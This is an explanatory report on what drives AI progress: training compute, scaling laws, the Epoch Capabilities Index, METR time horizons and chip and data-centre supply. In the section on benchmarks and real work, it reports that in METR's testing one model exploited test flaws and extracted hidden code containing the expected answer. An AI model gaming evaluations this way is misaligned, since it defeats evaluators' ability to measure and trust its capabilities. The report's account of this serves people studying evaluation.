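# What drives the pace of AI progress: compute, algorithms, data and the incentive to automate labour

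## What AI capability is and how its pace is measured

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems become able to do harder things. Researchers usually trace it to three inputs: the computation used for training, the training methods and the training data. Investors fund all three because they expect AI to do work that companies now pay people to do. Researchers dispute how much each input contributes, partly because of how capability is measured. Capability has no natural unit, so every claim about speed depends on how someone converts test results into numbers.

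### How developers build and run a language model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that read and write text (many also handle images and sound). A model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The capital of France is", a decent model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris".

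A model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and other data, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The prediction error is called the loss. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model.

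A pretrained model is good at continuing text but needs further training, called post-training, to become useful. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Since September 2024, this has produced "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model produces a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and act on the results. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

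### From many benchmarks to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as school mathematics problems with known answers or software bugs with tests that a correct repair must pass. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a test built on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At first the best models could hardly finish the game. Half a year later they were winning more than 90% of their runs at base difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. Results at that setting no longer distinguish the best models from one another, but at the hardest setting the top model wins only 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

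So a ten-year trend needs some way of joining old, easy tests to new, hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

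The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is shallow for benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems.

For example, on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) at 7% and OpenAI's o3 (ECI 144.25) at 84%. These two scores are enough to solve for the two unknowns, giving a difficulty of about 138.7 and a slope of about 0.30. The formula can then be checked against models that were not used in the calculation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking setting (ECI 139.2), it gives σ(0.30 × 0.5), or 54%, and the model scored 58%. For GPT-5 (ECI 150), it gives 97%, and the model scored 87%. These errors are typical of the method, which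 is roughly right but misses by several points.

Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores with least squares. This works even if no model was tested on every benchmark. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium and a hard one, the shared benchmark links all of them to the same scale. The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method.

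Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* has an arbitrary zero point and unit size, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores carry meaning. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.30, that factor is 1.35, so ten points multiply the odds by about 20. But ten points may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size in that sense, and that true capability might therefore look like a distorted version of any of the existing charts. This seems right, so any claim that progress doubled is relative to the scale used.

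A single number also doesn't fully describe a model's capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI adds that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) seem to do this more aggressively.

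### Where the index stands

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, holds the record with an ECI of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, shared by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October. Small gaps between the top models deserve little weight. Epoch AI recently moved to a Bayesian version of the ECI's statistical model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Under this version, Astra has only a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

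Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Elsewhere, Epoch AI cautions that it found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the leading model fifteen months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 fifteen months later. These comparisons exaggerate the speed-up, because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date and Fable 5.2's score, which Bogaart and colleagues rightly call "just one data point", is above even the recent trend.

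### Time horizons

A newcomer can't tell from an ECI of 174 what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time that tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR gets the number as follows, going by the account in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It assembles well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length *t* of the task. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success depending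 on the logarithm of the task's length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b\,\log_2 t)$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 0.8. The two can be far apart, and the gap widens as the curve gets flatter. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *b* of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. An 80% chance of success requires σ's argument to be 1.39, which means halving the two-hour task length about 2.3 times.

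An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the task, like a freelance contractor, who needs longer than an employee who knows the codebase.

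The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year and notes that the recent pace may have been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling every four months. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

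Cotra's post also shows how METR's task suite began to fail as a measure. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had only estimates of how long many of them would take a person. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

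The scale is uneven even within its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early exponential growth took relatively little improvement in the models, and a doubling in 2026 probably represents more improvement than a doubling did when horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

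### Benchmarks and real work

Nearly all the evidence above comes from tasks that a computer can mark. Most paid work, by contrast, comes with vague instructions and a lot of unwritten context, and often nobody knows for months whether it was any good. METR has acknowledged this from the start. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance fell substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

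To compare models with its staff, Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and about as much context as a new hire would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results, and that none could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the same result from a later round with the two models that then topped the ECI.

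The technology writer Ramez Naam states this doubt most sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam converts a model's ECI score into the METR time horizon that past data would imply, then compares the result with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The corresponding ratios for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, are 111 and 114. For the most capable models on September 1, 2026, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

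The twelve-minute horizon is much shorter than some of the tasks OpenAI described that same month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures differ because OpenAI's claim covers only well-defined tasks and the twelve-minute horizon requires an 80% success rate. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), is the source of Naam's OpenAI data. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from the same research that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If the two figures describe roughly the same work, success drops only from 80% to 46% as tasks become about fifteen times longer. With such a slow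 decline, the 50% horizon would be around two hours.

A curve that flat suggests that length is not the main reason agents fail inside OpenAI. Missing context, unclear requests or a weakness in particular kinds of work would produce the same pattern. By Udinmwen's account, agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks but handled 79% of checks on training runs. Some tasks may also be impossible as posed, an objection that Naam takes up. If more than one in five were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon of any length. The other figure in the ratio, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is also uncertain because it lies well beyond anything METR's older suite could measure. The factor of 133 combines a real gap with a strict threshold and a long extrapolation, so it should not be read as the amount by which benchmarks exaggerate.

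A constant gap would hardly matter for the *pace* of progress, though. If real-work horizons were always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, both would double on the same schedule, and real work would lag behind. Naam's claim that the gap is widening does bear on pace. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. This evidence is only suggestive so far, because it covers four months at one company and one threshold, with little data from Anthropic, whose models lead the ECI. The record of forecasts is also mixed, as Cotra's overtaken guess shows.

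METR's own researchers accept much of the diagnosis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in a METR post on the growing difficulty of measuring AI's research skills, added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon work. Long tasks make measurement harder because timing a person on weeks of work is expensive, even once. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its older suite in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

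Judgment is harder still to test, because it takes people to score it. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Meanwhile evaluators have come to rely partly on what the developers tell them. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it based this mainly on one machine-learning task together with a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic. (Its separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, most of which Anthropic kept out of the published version.)

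The safest reading is that AI is improving very quickly at work that a machine can check and more slowly at work that needs judgment, though nobody has established how much more slowly. Even the internal horizon that Naam cites against the forecasts is growing.

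## Training compute and how fast it grows

Compute is the easiest of the three inputs to count, because an arithmetic operation in 2020 is the same as one in 2026. But leading developers publish little about how they train their models, so most recent figures are outsiders' estimates.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations to produce a prediction. Training also requires working out how a small change in each parameter would have affected the loss. The training software does this by working backwards from the error, layer by layer. At each layer it does two calculations, each about as large as the original one. One gives the change to make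 to that layer's parameters, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. That adds 4*N* operations, for 6*N* in total. Over *D* training tokens, training compute *C* is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models *N* counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another, which is small unless the text is very long. It also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model uses more operations to generate its attempts.

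By the formula, training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts the largest estimated run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as much. A developer could reach that size by making both the model and the dataset 2.8 times as large.

If a developer reveals neither *N* nor *D*, an outsider can start from the hardware instead:

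$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It's well below 100% because chips often wait for data and for one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, and less for reinforcement learning.

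The hardware formula can be used to roughly check the Astra figure. OpenAI told reporters that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This is presumably the Abilene site, which Epoch AI estimates had the computing power of about 250,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2026. Each H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The whole site would need about four months to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations at 35% utilisation, or nearly ten months at 15%. Four months is a believable length for a training run, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

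### Growth since 2020

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds over five years to an increase of between about 1,000-fold and nearly 8,000-fold. Our World in Data gives 4.3-fold a year for a wider set of notable models since 2010, so rapid growth began well before the current boom.

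The latest records don't fit the trend well. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Astra came fourteen months later and used less than twice as much compute, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have meant more than six times as much.

Part of this slowdown is real. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns at the time (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs in that period, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, often didn't produce the best models, so a trend in the largest runs can overstate the compute used to train the best ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes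 that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had continued its earlier hundredfold jumps. Astra reached roughly that scale a year later. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra did.

Missing data could explain the rest. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic isn't among them, even though its Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its recent training runs may have used less compute than those seven, but it's at least as likely that nobody outside the company can estimate how much they used.

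The available estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but for the video model Sora Turbo the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI also used benchmark scores to identify models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. This is sensible for listing large models, but compute estimates that depend on scores can't be used to test whether compute improves scores.

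Even a developer with full records would have to decide what counts as a model's training compute. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. This matters for Astra because OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising its training.

The fivefold rate therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well. Since then, the largest publicly known run has grown much more slowly, and public evidence is not enough to tell whether the largest actual run has too.

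### Spending, better chips and longer runs

A developer can buy more compute by spending more or by getting more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that each year the cost of training grows 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is very close to the measured rate.

The match is partly luck. Epoch AI fitted the 1.49 only to chip sales from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66, while the compute trend starts in 2020. Within those three years, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure also measures the theoretical speed of newly bought chips, whereas a training run may use older chips at a fraction of their peak speed, often rented from a cloud company. The cost trend also depends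 on the period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which multiplied by 1.49 gives only 3.6. Still, spending appears to be the larger factor on all of these figures.

The cost figure already includes the length of training, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. To separate out its effect, we can divide compute into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the time they run. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) to the number of chips, depending on how many top models the sample includes, and about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Faster chips would then account for most of the remaining fifth to quarter.

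Longer training runs will soon stop adding to compute growth. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. On the current trend, frontier runs reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. If Astra's run really took about four months, OpenAI still has some room to lengthen its runs.

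### Runs, companies and the world's chips

Four quantities are easy to confuse, since people call all of them "AI compute". They grow at different rates.

| Quantity | Recent level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | About 5× since 2020 |
| One company's compute for experiments, final runs and serving users | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI, end of 2025) | About 4× in 2024 and 2025 |
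| The world's stock of AI chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 3.3× since 2022 |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | Roughly 4 million H100-equivalents (late 2025) | 2.5× since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023 |

The company figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into chips. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The world total includes chips that were not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

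Epoch AI's figure for growth in the world's stock of compute, 3.3-fold a year, is better read as an average since 2022 than as the current rate. Epoch AI presents it as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes a trend fitted to the amount of compute sold each quarter. If sales grew at a constant rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. But sales growth has fallen, and growth in the stock follows with a delay. Suppose the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, with about 13 million of it added that year. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry adds 33 million in 2026 and the stock grows 2.7-fold. In 2027 the stock grows about 2.6-fold.

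It is unclear whether sales growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs that it is, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips suggest the opposite. Their total computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

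A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. A single training run can also grow faster than its company's total compute by using a larger share of it. Abilene's 250,000 H100-equivalents were about 15% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

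### Experiments and final runs

Most of a developer's research compute never goes into a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion figure comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the $1 billion being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. With four years, total spending would be $7 billion, and final runs would make up about 7% of it. The cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the final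 runs, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million with all the low values and $1.2 billion with all the high ones.

Final training runs also account for a minority of research spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

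Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one family of video models, without which its share falls to around 12%. Three companies are too few to say much more.

These are shares of spending. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is higher. For example, if their utilisation is twice as high, final runs that account for 10% of spending perform about 18% of the operations.

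The split also explains how a developer can train a smaller model while expanding its research. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released the relatively small GPT-5. Someone looking only at final-run compute would think OpenAI was cutting back.

### What limits supply

An AI chip needs advanced logic circuits, fast memory and a packaging step that joins them, and a shortage of any one of these delays the finished product. Supply has been tight relative to demand. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic securing more capacity.

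Chips also need buildings and electricity. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months in power (2.3-fold a year) and every seven months in computing capacity (3.3-fold a year). Sites are therefore getting about 1.4 times as much computation from each watt every year, so more efficient chips slow the growth in power demand but don't stop it.

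Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, measured from the first visible land clearing to the point where the site can draw one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates these dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. The dates are approximate, since clouds can hide a site and companies disagree about what "operational" means. When Epoch AI first published its data, build times ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

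Construction workers may become scarce as well. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* says the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site employs more than 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers. The US has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. The source admits this calculation is naive, because builders get more efficient with practice and wouldn't start every site at the same time.

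Slow construction makes the near future easier to predict, since any data centre that opens in 2028 is probably visible already. Colossus 2 is now the largest known site, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Astra, the largest run would be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Hyperion could complete it in about ten weeks at 35% utilisation if Meta gave the whole site to that run, so physical capacity doesn't rule out the trend for the next year or so.

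### Expectations through 2030

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". It is much more doubtful in its May newsletter on the frontier labs, and the argument there is better because it is based on finances.

Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year for five years, a comparable frontier run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. Combined with a 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar, this accounts for the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales since 2024. Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, quadrupling their own compute every year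 would require industry spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, rather than 1.7-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030.

The whole economy would have to accelerate extraordinarily to pay for this, and Epoch AI calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The newsletter's timing is approximate because it depends on how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic gain share. So far they show little sign of stopping. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

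Chip production is matching or exceeding a forecast that recently looked aggressive. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach that level during 2027 and end the year near 140 million.

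Frontier training compute will most likely keep growing several-fold a year until about 2028, then slow towards the growth rate of the chip supply. Even if spending stopped rising, each year's purchases would add to the stock of chips, and each new generation would deliver more compute for the same money.

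## Why more compute makes models better

Developers pay for ever larger training runs because they can roughly predict the results. As training compute rises, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap runs and extend it to a large, expensive one. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law.

The idea became influential with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, so each doubling of a given input cut the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

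The best-known formula today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss after pretraining, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because it could not always tell whether "She ordered a" continues with "coffee" or "taxi". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

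The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of its figures and repeated the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded its constants too much. The corrected version is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

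### The best use of a fixed budget

Training compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. A model can be too small to make use of all the text, or so large that it is trained on too little text to make use of its size.

To find the best split, suppose the developer adds 1% to *N* and takes 1% off *D*. The parameter term shrinks by about α per cent of its value, and the data term grows by about β per cent of its value. At the optimum the two changes cancel, so

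$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* gives the best model size for any budget *C*:

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the corrected constants, *G* is about 0.12 and the exponent is 0.51. The matching exponent for *D* is 0.49. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow almost equally, each by a little over threefold when compute rises tenfold. The formula then gives these values:

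| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold rise in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above *E*, so each reduction is smaller than the last. The lower rows are only illustrative because they assume far more compute than was used for the models in the fit. The standard error of *E* (0.03) is also larger than the last reduction in the table.

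Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, including a gain of more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Gopher's data term is 0.13 and its parameter term only 0.05, so it mainly lacked training text.

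Gopher was typical of models built when Kaplan and colleagues' advice was standard. They had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. This advice was wrong partly because of how they measured loss. Developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for these adjustments in all their models and measured losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also attribute the error to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models and to parameter counts that left out the embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens. They estimate that switching to Chinchilla's split was equivalent to using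 3.7 times the compute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the corrected advice holds up well under various changes to the original analysis. The exact formula is less certain, and an alternative in *Skaling* (2026) usually predicts losses more accurately.

### Why developers go past the optimum

Developers now usually train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay to run the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run because producing each token takes about 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters.

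By the formula, a 48-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss as the 96-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table if it were trained on 2.5 times as many tokens, which would take 26% more training compute. The smaller model would then use half as much compute for every token it processed. After about 2.7 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would equal the extra compute used in training.

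The smaller the model, the more training compute it needs to reach the same loss. A model a quarter of the original size would need 4.5 times the original training compute, and one less than about a seventh of the size could never reach that loss, however much text it was trained on.

Frontier models are now trained at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). One reason is that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, so a small model saves money even before release. For a fixed training budget, 100 times the ratio means a model a tenth of the optimal size. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for that model, which an optimally sized model could reach with less than a fifth of the compute. Developers who go that far give up a lot of training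 efficiency for a model that costs a tenth as much to run. They also use up the limited supply of text much faster.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

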